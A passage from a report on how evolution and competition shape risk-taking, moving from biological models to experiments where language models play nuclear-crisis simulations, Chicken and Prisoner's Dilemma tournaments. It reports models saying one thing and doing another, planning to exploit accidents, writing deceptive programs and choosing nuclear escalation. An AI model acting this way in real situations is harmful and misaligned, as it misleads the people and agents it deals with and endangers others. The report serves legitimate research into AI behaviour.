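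| 4 | 25% | 30% | 34% | Mixture, about 45% gamblers |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 24% | Mixture, about 81% gamblers |
| 6 | 16.7% | 30% | 16.8% | Mixture, about 99% gamblers |
| 7 | 14% | 30% | 12% | Gamblers take over |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 4% | Gamblers take over |

When two entrants compete and the higher score wins, a gamble does better than a safe entry only if it outscores the safe entry more than half the time, regardless of their average scores. Dekel and Scotchmer compare a sure score of 1 with two gambles that also average 1. The first gamble scores 1.5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, and it drives out the safe entry. The second scores 2.5 one-third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, and it loses to the safe entry. But the second gamble beats the first in five contests out of nine, so each of the three choices beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

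In large groups, success depends on the chance of a very high score. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that if one lottery is more likely than each of the others to produce the highest scores, it takes over once groups are large enough. The groups may have to be very large. If the gamble above succeeded only 1% of the time, its average score would be 0.02, compared with 1 for the safe entry, but it would still take over in groups of 645 or more.

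The result is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest and one winner produces the entire next generation. Suppose one lottery gives 1 or 2 and another gives 0 or 2, each with equal chance. The first is never worse, but in a large population somebody almost always scores 2, so the difference between 0 and 1 hardly ever matters. The population switches between the two types, spending about half of its time with each. Dekel and Scotchmer show that a lottery prevails in this setting if it can reach scores that the other cannot. The gamble in the ten-player contest meets this condition, because a safe entry never scores more than 1.

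They wanted to know whether such contests over mates could explain why men take more risks than women. They cite a study of elephant seals in which fewer than one male in ten ever bred. They acknowledge that the evidence for a link with human behaviour is at best indirect.

### How many prizes there are

Most competitions have more than one winner. In *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, Kolodny and Stern (2017) simulated populations in which half of the agents initially took a sure payoff of 10 and half took a gamble that paid 5 or 15 with equal chance. When only the top 10% left offspring, the parents were nearly always gamblers, because about half of the gamblers had scored 15. When the top 75% left offspring, every cautious agent was among them, and the cautious strategy won.

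The result also depends on how the gamble's payoffs are distributed. A gamble that pays 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise still averages 10. But when the top 20% leave offspring, caution now wins, because too few gamblers succeed to fill those places and cautious agents take the rest.

Gambling can win with a much milder bias towards high scorers. In another set of simulations, the number of offspring was proportional to the payoff raised to a power. With a power of 1.26, a gambler averages about 4% more offspring than a cautious agent. Gamblers took over in all 10,000 runs with a population of 1,000, but in only 52.5% of runs with a population of 10, where luck mostly decided the outcome.

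These results apply when a single gamble decides the contest. If the prize in the ten-player contest went to the highest total over ten rounds, a lone gambler would win less than 6% of the time, because luck evens out and the gamble's low average starts to matter. A long competition with many small tests therefore favours steady performers more than one big test does.

### Biases that make up for other mistakes

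Agents can also take too many risks because they overrate themselves, even if they have no taste for risk. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009), two agents each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that agent gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each agent misjudges its rival's strength by a random amount and claims the resource if it believes it is stronger.

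When agents' errors about their rivals' strength are all the same size and equally likely to be too high or too low, and r is more than 1.5 times c, the only stable population consists of agents that overrate their own strength by exactly the size of that error. When the errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence evolves if r is above about 0.7 times c, and underconfidence evolves if it is below that. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at the threshold. Larger errors about rivals lead to a larger bias in either direction.

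The threshold is low because the rival may not claim. Suppose an agent is evenly matched with a rival who claims half of the time. If the agent claims, it gets r when the rival stays out and an average of r/2 − c when the rival also claims. Its expected payoff is 0.75r − 0.5c, which is positive whenever r is more than two-thirds of c. An agent that claims only when it believes it is stronger misses such opportunities, and overconfidence leads it to take them.

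Opponents in this model cannot see how confident an agent is, so the advantage of overconfidence does not come from intimidation. This is compatible with the finding that hidden preferences don't help unless they lead to the best reply, because overconfidence here corrects a crude rule for deciding when to claim. An agent that worked out the expected value of claiming would gain nothing by overrating itself. Johnson and Fowler suggest that a biased rule may have been easier or faster for evolution to produce than such a calculation. They also show that Hawk-Dove is a special case of the model, in which hawks are infinitely overconfident and doves infinitely underconfident, and that moderately overconfident agents beat both.

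Risk-seeking can similarly make up for randomness in an agent's choices. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated agents that repeatedly choose between two random gambles and sometimes pick the one they value less. With 15 types of agent, risk-seeking did best when choices were very random, and risk neutrality did best when they were more consistent. When 1,000 randomly generated strategies competed in each of 10,000 environments, the winners tended to be risk-seeking. Wu and Pulcu attribute this to the winners tracking the difference in expected value between the gambles more precisely and so making fewer poor choices, which means the result is not evidence that long shots are worth taking.

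### Private and shared luck

So far each gambler's luck has been separate from everyone else's. Now suppose that agents grow in number instead of competing for one prize. A cautious type multiplies by 1.1 every round. A risk-taking type doubles or halves, with equal chance.

If each risk-taker flips its own coin, about half double and half halve in every round, so the type as a whole grows by a factor of (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 per round. After 20 rounds it has grown 87-fold, compared with less than 7-fold for the cautious type.

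If one coin flip per round decides the outcome for all risk-takers, a typical history has equal numbers of good and bad rounds. The doublings and halvings cancel out, so the type has a growth factor of √(2 × 0.5) = 1 per round and does not grow. The average over all histories is still 87-fold growth after 20 rounds, but a few very lucky histories account for most of that average. The chance that the risk-takers are ahead of the cautious type is 25% after 20 rounds and below 10% after 100.

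Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give the general rule that a type grows at the ordinary average of its possible growth factors when risks are independent, but at the geometric mean of those factors, which is always lower, when risks are shared. Evolution should therefore make agents more averse to a shared risk than to an identical private one.

Robatto and Szentes objected that the difference between shared and private risk depends on treating generations as separate steps. If good and bad periods change a population's birth rate continuously, and age doesn't affect births or deaths, a shared gamble over growth rates is as good as getting the average rate for certain. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), they distinguish such changes in birth and death rates from natural disasters that reduce the population at once. Robson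 and Samuelson replied that the difference generally returns once fertility or mortality depends on age, although shared risk is not always the worse kind.

Robson and Robalino also describe an experiment by Oprea and Robalino that tested for this difference in people. Each participant stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. Participants earned money for each box if the laser missed their stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral person would stack 25, and people playing alone averaged 19.5. Participants took slightly less risk when the same laser shot also decided the earnings of 30 others, even when their choice had no effect on those people. The reduction was about as large as the difference in risk-taking between men and women.

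Some boldness can survive when risk is shared. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, studied populations in which some members gamble and others don't. In the example above, a lineage grows fastest if about 31% of its members gamble in each round. It then multiplies by 1.375 in good rounds and 0.917 in bad ones, which amounts to 12.3% growth per round, compared with 10% if everyone is cautious. This requires both bold and cautious parents to have some offspring of the other type. If each type produced only its own kind, the bold would still fall behind.

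### Caution in small populations

Even private risks can be a disadvantage in a small population. In a simple example, two agents' offspring fill a fixed number of places in proportion to the agents' payoffs. One agent always earns 10, and the other earns 5 or 15 with equal probability. The risk-taker gets 60% of the places after a success and 33% after a failure, or 47% on average, because its own success raises the total payoff used to calculate its share. The geneticist John Gillespie showed this disadvantage as a fitness reduction equal to the variance divided by the population size.

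Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, tested the idea with simulated agents. Each agent inherited a probability of success, p. It received 1/p if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so it received 1 on average whatever its p. Without selection, p would average 0.5. In populations of 100, it rose to an average of 0.69 over about 950 generations, so safer strategies had an advantage. They had little or no advantage in populations of 5,000 or 10,000.

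A large population divided into small groups also became cautious. With 128 groups of 128 agents, this happened regardless of how many agents moved between groups. The effect weakened if agents repeated the gamble several times in their lives or if the gamble contributed only a small part of their total payoff.

Kolodny and Stern found a smaller effect that did not depend on population size. When offspring were proportional to payoff, cautious agents took over in 53% to 56% of runs in populations of every size from 10 to 1,000. They attribute the disagreement with Hintze and colleagues to small differences between the models. One difference may be mutation. The penalty on variance shrinks as the population grows, but a larger population also takes longer to settle on one type by chance, so the penalty has more time to act. Hintze's agents, however, mutated at a constant rate of 1%, which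 would outweigh the weak penalty in a large population.

Either way, this force is weak compared with the effect of letting only the top few reproduce. Cautious agents won slightly more than half of these runs, whereas gamblers almost always won when only the top 10% left offspring. Inheritance can also make selection favour risk-taking. In *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking* (Stern, 2010), natural selection favoured the cautious species until offspring could inherit a small part of what their parents had won or lost. It then overwhelmingly favoured a species that took long shots, even when a losing choice left 90% of individuals sterile.

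### A disaster that spares nobody

Shared risk held back the risk-takers in the coin example because it harmed them but not the cautious type. The result is very different if a disaster destroys everyone.

Suppose reckless agents multiply 10% faster than cautious ones, and in each round there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills the whole population. Let R and C be the numbers of reckless and cautious agents, g the growth factor of the cautious type, and S the fraction of everyone who survives the round. The ratio of reckless to cautious agents after the round is

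(1.1 × g × S × R) / (g × S × C) = 1.1 × R/C.

S cancels out, so as long as anybody is left, the ratio grows by 10% per round however severe the danger is. After 50 rounds it has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A population that started out 1% reckless is then 54% reckless, if it has survived. The chance that it survives all 50 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

Selection depends on how well agents do relative to each other, so it never favours caution about a danger that falls equally on all of them, even if the reckless agents are its only cause. The table shows how much the outcome depends on whom the disaster hits.

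| The 1% risk of death falls on | Result after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Each reckless agent separately | The ratio of reckless to cautious agents has risen about 71-fold |
| All reckless agents together | 60% chance that the ratio has risen 117-fold; otherwise only cautious agents are left |
| Everyone together | 60% chance that the ratio has risen 117-fold; otherwise nobody is left |

If each reckless agent faced its own separate risk, selection would turn against recklessness once that risk exceeded about 9% per round, because it would then outweigh the 10% advantage. If all reckless agents died together, cautious agents would eventually make up the whole population. If cautious agents died along with them, no level of risk would favour caution, and anyone who studied only the surviving populations would see recklessness succeed every time.

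The danger may also be small at first and grow as reckless agents spread, so early safety would be a poor guide to later risk. Suppose the chance of disaster in each round is proportional to the share of reckless agents and reaches 1% when everyone is reckless. A population that starts with 1% reckless agents then has a 92% chance of surviving the first 50 rounds, but only a 65% chance of surviving the next 50.

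An agent that can look ahead might choose caution to protect itself, but its incentive is weak. If one of ten equally reckless agents becomes cautious, it gives up its 10% growth advantage and lowers the chance of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point. This is worthwhile only if it considers everyone's destruction more than 1,000 times as bad as growing 10% more slowly for a round. An AI developer in a race would face a similar choice if an accident could harm everyone.

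In evolutionary suicide, a population adapts in a way that endangers its own survival. It occurs in many ecological models, though *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that it has received little empirical study. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists traits that may benefit individuals but make a species more likely to die out, including large body size in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants.

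In nature, other species survive such an extinction, so selection between species can work against the trait. Selection between separate populations of one species could do the same if reckless agents seldom moved between them. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) argue in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* that what looks like selection between groups can arise merely because some individuals' risks are highly correlated. When a disaster threatens everyone, the whole population is one such group, and there is no safer group to replace it.

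## Language models in simulated nuclear crises and Chicken games

In the models discussed so far, the theorist decides how reckless each agent is. With large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, researchers have to learn how reckless they are by watching them play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three of them in charge of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three.

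Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. On every turn, each side chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne placed the options on a scale from −95 to 1,000. A tactical nuclear strike counted as 450, a threat to destroy cities as 850 and full-scale nuclear war as 1,000.

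Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an action in public and chose one in private, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time and saw the results afterwards. Actions at nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised them by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

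On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side that took a 5-point lead won immediately. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

### Which disposition won

The table leaves out the games that models played against their own copies.

| Model | Behaviour | All games won | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reliable at low levels, often went beyond its announcements at nuclear ones | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
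| GPT-5.2 | Restrained without a deadline, aggressive with one | 6 of 12 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Erratic | 4 of 12 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time to the other two models, although it had the stronger nuclear forces. It made many threats in these games but rarely acted on them. Payne thinks it lost because its rivals believed in its restraint and took advantage of it. In its private notes, Claude described GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer.

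Gemini did worst overall. It did what it had announced only half the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2. On 29% of its turns it described unpredictability as part of its strategy, and it once called its reputation "a tool, not just a trait". Some of this came from Payne's instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic. But the models swapped roles between games, and Claude still described its strategy this way on only 14% of its turns, while GPT-5.2 never did.

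Schelling's argument does not necessarily predict that a player like Gemini would win concessions. A driver who throws away the steering wheel becomes completely predictable, but Gemini did less than it had announced about as often as it did more. A rival could not be sure that Gemini would carry out a threat, or that it would stop if the rival gave way.

Claude's deception was more selective. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle range, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. Its rivals could see this pattern in the record of past turns but did not adapt to it. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never carried out the threat.

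Claude leads overall partly because of the schedule. Half of its games against the other models had no deadline, compared with a third of theirs. With the same mix of games as the others, its win rates would average 56%.

### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a deadline was approaching. In a typical game without a deadline, it went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, its median peak escalation was 900, a level between threatening cities and issuing a final warning. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one.

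In one scenario, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win an entire mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a tactical strike and won. In another game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and thought that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

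This resembles gambling in a winner-take-all contest more than commitment. GPT-5.2 had little to lose by trying something unlikely to work, and it benefited from surprise because its rivals still expected restraint. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 created that expectation on purpose.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. On this view, the training raised the threshold for escalation without ruling it out. Payne acknowledges that outsiders cannot confirm this explanation without knowing more about how OpenAI trained the model.

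The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, and some of these encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy their nation's independence and that they had to consider all options. There were also few games. Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. If every game were a coin toss, a split this clean would happen one time in 32.

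### Threats, concessions and accidents

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them, and held firm or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude 34, and opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate for both. Opponents de-escalated after only 4 of the 28 turns (14%) in which a model used a tactical nuclear weapon. These figures don't show how much the threats achieved, because opponents may also de-escalate when nobody has threatened them.

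Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, starting with a symbolic gesture. No model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return its forces to their original positions, which happened 45 times, in about 7% of choices. Otherwise, models de-escalated by attacking less severely or applying less pressure.

Threats work in Chicken because they make the other driver swerve. In the simulated crises, threats seldom made opponents back down, but nuclear escalation still gained territory directly. Claude therefore seems to have won by escalating further than its rivals rather than by frightening them into concessions.

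Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate, so an accident could give a player a reputation for recklessness even if it wasn't reckless. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both noted in private that an accident might have made them look more willing to take risks, and Gemini planned to exploit this.

Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent first strike. The other two cases resulted from the accident rule, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other.

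Payne takes this as evidence that GPT-5.2 still had a limit under pressure. But the final warning was only one step below full-scale war, so any accident at that level would start the war. By choosing the warning, GPT-5.2 accepted a 5% to 15% chance of the outcome it was trying to avoid.

### What the scoring left out

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that willingness to escalate often mattered more than capability. This is partly because the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further.

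In Chicken, a crash is the worst result for both drivers. In Payne's simulation, however, when both sides used nuclear weapons, both lost some forces but one could still win. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both chose full-scale war on the same turn. Payne compares the structure to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Damage did not carry over to the next game.

When a model plays against a copy of itself, the win rate doesn't show how far the game escalated. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear levels by turn 4, and one defeated the other on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Because every game has one winner, both pairs have an average win rate of 50%, although only the first fought a nuclear war.

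Payne's tournament did not include selection among the models. If it had, with wins as the material payoff, selection would have favoured Claude's behaviour in games without deadlines and GPT-5.2's in games with them, since each had a winning record against both rivals in those conditions. This is like Hawk-Dove, where hawks take over when the harm from an injury is smaller than the value of the prize. A scoring rule that made nuclear war worse than defeat might favour a different model.

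### Models often yield in Chicken

Two of the same models were much less aggressive when a collision would hurt them. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 379 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of Chicken, matching each model with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 91% of the scenarios. The average was 77%, with a low of 36% for Qwen3 8B, a small model, and a high of 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In many scenarios, the combined payoff is as high when one side yields as when both do, so these figures mainly reflect how often the models avoided a collision.

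In Cobben and colleagues' 490 scenarios with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash reached the best combined outcome only 18% of the time and GPT-5.2 59% of the time. Both models were much better at avoiding mutual harm in Chicken, where pressing ahead against an aggressive rival would be their own worst choice. This supports the view that Payne's scoring accounts for some of the escalation in the crisis games. Incentives are only part of the explanation, since Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best combined outcome in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

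Yielding can also score higher than going straight. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten smaller models play single rounds of Chicken against each other, 300 times for each pairing. Two versions of IBM's Granite model never went straight and had the two highest scores, about 87 out of 100. A third went straight in 96% of rounds and had the lowest score, just under 70.

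Those scores roughly fit the payoffs from the start of this report, with a crash set at −10, if the models went straight in a little over a third of all rounds. Going straight stops being worthwhile once opponents do it in one round in ten. The rate here was well above that, so the pool already contained too many reckless models for another to benefit. In a pool of models that always swerved, the ranking would be reversed. The three Granite models also show that systems from the same developer can have opposite dispositions.

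It is less clear whether higher stakes make models more careful. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ordinary Chicken and a high-stakes version. An index of risk-taking was below 0.09 for 20 of the models, but it combines both versions of Chicken with two games about communication, so it does not isolate the effect of stakes.

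Raising the stakes can also have opposite effects. A driver has more reason to swerve if the crash would be worse, but more reason to keep going if losing would be worse. Payne's scenarios about first strikes and regime survival emphasised the danger of losing, so they are not evidence of how models respond when only the crash becomes more harmful.

### Pre-emptive attack

Fear of being attacked can also start a fight between agents that would both prefer peace. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play against copies of themselves. In each period, an agent could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Chicken, with attacking a peaceful opponent best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing.

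Each of the four conditions had 80 games of up to 10 periods.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% |
| Two agents who know there are 10 periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

In the basic condition, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was that doing so "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet never started a war in this condition. Its stated reason was that an unknown number of peaceful periods was worth more than one successful attack.

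When Sonnet knew there would be exactly 10 periods, all of its games ended in war, and three-quarters of the wars began in the first period. The usual argument for attacking early is that nobody can punish an attack in the last period, so each side expects one then and wants to attack in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

A known end does not always have such a strong effect. Affonso told models that they would play ten rounds of each Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 56% of final rounds, when their opponents could no longer reward or punish them.

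### What messages change

Chupilkin's result for messages is surprising because agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in this condition began in the first period. The other agent's messages therefore cannot explain why fewer wars began in that period. Knowing that they could communicate seems to have made the agents more willing to wait. Once peace had lasted for one period, it nearly always continued, with or without messages.

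Messages also raised the share of wars with only one attacker, from just under half to 79%. Some GPT-5 agents used messages to propose rules, such as announcing any attack one round in advance. Another answered a peaceful proposal by saying that attacking was the better choice and that it was attacking.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) studied cheap talk, meaning nonbinding messages that don't affect payoffs, in games that included Snowdrift, which has the same order of payoffs as Chicken. Each player gets 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Pairs of small open models played ten rounds, and in half of the games they exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice.

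Without messages, two of the four models kept switching between their options. In 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen models, both players switched after every round. Most of these pairs yielded together in one round and collided in the next, earning an average of 1.5 per round instead of the 3 they would have earned if both had always yielded.

Messages reduced the average rate of switching in Snowdrift by 52 percentage points. Across all four games in the study, they also increased cooperative choices by 18 to 23 points and raised average payoffs. Much of the benefit may have come from the models acting more consistently, and inconsistency is a different problem from recklessness. In five cases, all with stories about social life or teamwork, messages made behaviour less stable.

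The same channel can carry threats. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) includes a transcript from a three-player game of Chicken with a chat between rounds. After one player had repeatedly gone straight, a second warned that it and the third player would both go straight against the first unless the first promised to yield. The message did not bind the second or third player to carry out the threat, unlike the bet in Schelling's house example.

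## Evolutionary tournaments of language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the winners multiplied. Payne's crisis simulations, a year later, ranked three models, but the winners did not multiply. In each round of the tournaments, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. A player who defected on a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got 0.

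The population had 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic computer strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. Each agent played every other agent, and then each type's numbers changed according to the formula

new number = old number × (type's average score per move ÷ average across types)²

After rounding the results and adjusting the total back to 24, Payne and Alloui-Cros started the next phase. Each tournament had five phases.

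### How a short future rewards defection

The tournaments differed in the chance p that a match would end after each round. Suppose a player's opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. A match lasts 1/p rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates earns 3 per round, or 3/p on average. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/p on average. Always defecting earns more when p is above 50%.

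The next table shows these totals, calculated without the tournament's limit of 30 rounds per match, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since replaced both of these small models.

| Chance of ending | Always cooperate / always defect | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Final population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 / 14 | 85% | 88% | 2 Gemini, 3 GPT-4o mini, 19 others |
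| 25% | 12 / 8 | 77% | 87% | Unchanged |
| 75% | 4 / 5.3 | 2% | 96% | 16 Gemini, 8 Suspicious Tit-for-Tat |

In the 10% tournament, the most successful type was a responsive agent that estimated which simple strategy its opponent was using and chose the best reply. It grew from two copies to seven.

In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. In one explanation of its choices, it cited the 75% chance of the match ending but still gave "foster trust" as an aim. The only survivor besides Gemini was Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. Most matches lasted one round, so it nearly always defected too. By the end, almost everyone defected and earned about 1 point per round, a third of what cooperators would have earned from each other.

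Gemini was much less ruthless when it expected longer matches. A separate tournament, in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, began with four copies each of Gemini, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the responsive strategy and a random player. Gemini cooperated 93% of the time and ended with six copies, as did the responsive strategy. Claude ended with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude grew despite being the most forgiving; it cooperated 63% of the time right after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini.

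Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Rounding also hid small differences, because a type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, or 13% below to lose one. The unchanged population in the 25% tournament is therefore weak evidence that all twelve types were equally fit.

### Programs that opponents can read

Spite could spread only if rivals saw it and responded, and computer programs offer a way to make a disposition visible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents submit programs that could read each other's code before choosing their moves. The model Kimi K2 wrote all the programs, under three sets of instructions:

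- Payoff maximisers tried only to get the highest score.
- Cooperative agents tried to score well without deceiving or exploiting anyone.
- Deceptive agents could mislead opponents, including through the way their code looked.

Each pair of agents met ten times and played ten rounds each time. Between meetings, the agents saw each other's previous programs and wrote new ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs for each pairing in the replicator dynamics.

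In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mix. Payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is easy to program. An equivalent for the Coin Game must also track positions and coins.

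Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more than the other types did, and only they used feints often. But they did not score much higher than the agents they tried to deceive. Their opponents could study a trick after one meeting and prepare for it before the next. From the second meeting on, only about 10% of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

This leaves open whether readable code makes deception unprofitable. The main experiments had no version with hidden code for comparison, and an all-deceptive population was still stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After the first meeting, the programs also read each other's code much less and relied more on the record of play. Access to a program's code also does not perfectly reveal its disposition. In a separate test, Kimi K2 was at best 87% accurate at predicting whether a program would cooperate for ten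 rounds with an opponent that always cooperated.

### Can aggressive strategies take over?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested dispositions by telling models what attitude to take. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and turned these into programs. They then ran a Moran process with 12 agents:

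1. Every agent plays 1,000 rounds against every other, using a random strategy of its own attitude in each match.
2. One agent, more likely a high scorer, produces a copy of itself.
3. The copy replaces an agent chosen at random.
4. The process repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

If attitude made no difference to payoffs, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs when they started as four of the twelve, and in 67% when they started as eight.

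*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese laboratories. The table gives the share of runs in which aggressive agents took over when the prompt described the game directly. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
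| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Willis and colleagues) | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| ChatGPT-4o (Willis and colleagues) | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |

Without noise, Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated, and its other strategies quickly retaliated. An aggressive agent therefore earned about 1.0 per round against any opponent, while cooperative and neutral agents earned 3.0 from each other. Even with eight aggressive agents in the population, a cooperative agent's payoffs per round against its 11 opponents add up to 17.0, compared with 11.0 for an aggressive agent. GLM's aggressive agents took over more often than Qwen's because they were less aggressive, cooperating about 30% of the time. For GLM, the same calculation gives 23.1 for a cooperative agent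 and 19.7 for an aggressive one.

Models also wrote more successful aggressive strategies after criticising and revising their first attempts. For Qwen, this raised the share of aggressive takeovers from 19% to 43% when aggressive agents started in the majority. Willis and colleagues had seen a similar improvement in ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies and attribute the improvement to more cooperation.

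ChatGPT-4o's original aggressive strategies succeeded for a different reason. They averaged 1.81 against each other, while cooperative and neutral strategies averaged only 1.55 against them. Aggression was therefore evolutionarily stable, and an aggressive majority won about as often as expected by chance.

Noise helped aggressive strategies in nearly every comparison in the table. Without noise, a player who suddenly defects must have meant to. Willis and colleagues suggest that when a defection could be an accident, retaliation is harder to justify, so restrained aggression is more likely to go unpunished. Accidents can also start conflicts between cooperators. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies played each other, noise cut their average payoff from almost 3 to about 2, which removed much of their advantage.

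### How much depends on the laboratory?

When the three attitudes started in equal numbers without noise, four of the six differences between the Chinese laboratories were statistically significant. The average rate of aggressive takeover was 5%. Zúñiga Bolívar's earlier study of newer Western models, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), found the same average, with rates of 2% each for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates thus differed more within each group of laboratories than between the two groups.

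*Not a Monolith* used GPT-5.4 Mini to turn all the Chinese models' strategies into programs, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison. It presents this as a departure from Willis and colleagues, but they also used a single model, ChatGPT-4o. When a DeepSeek model was used instead to convert a tenth of the strategies, the takeover rates changed by at most four percentage points.

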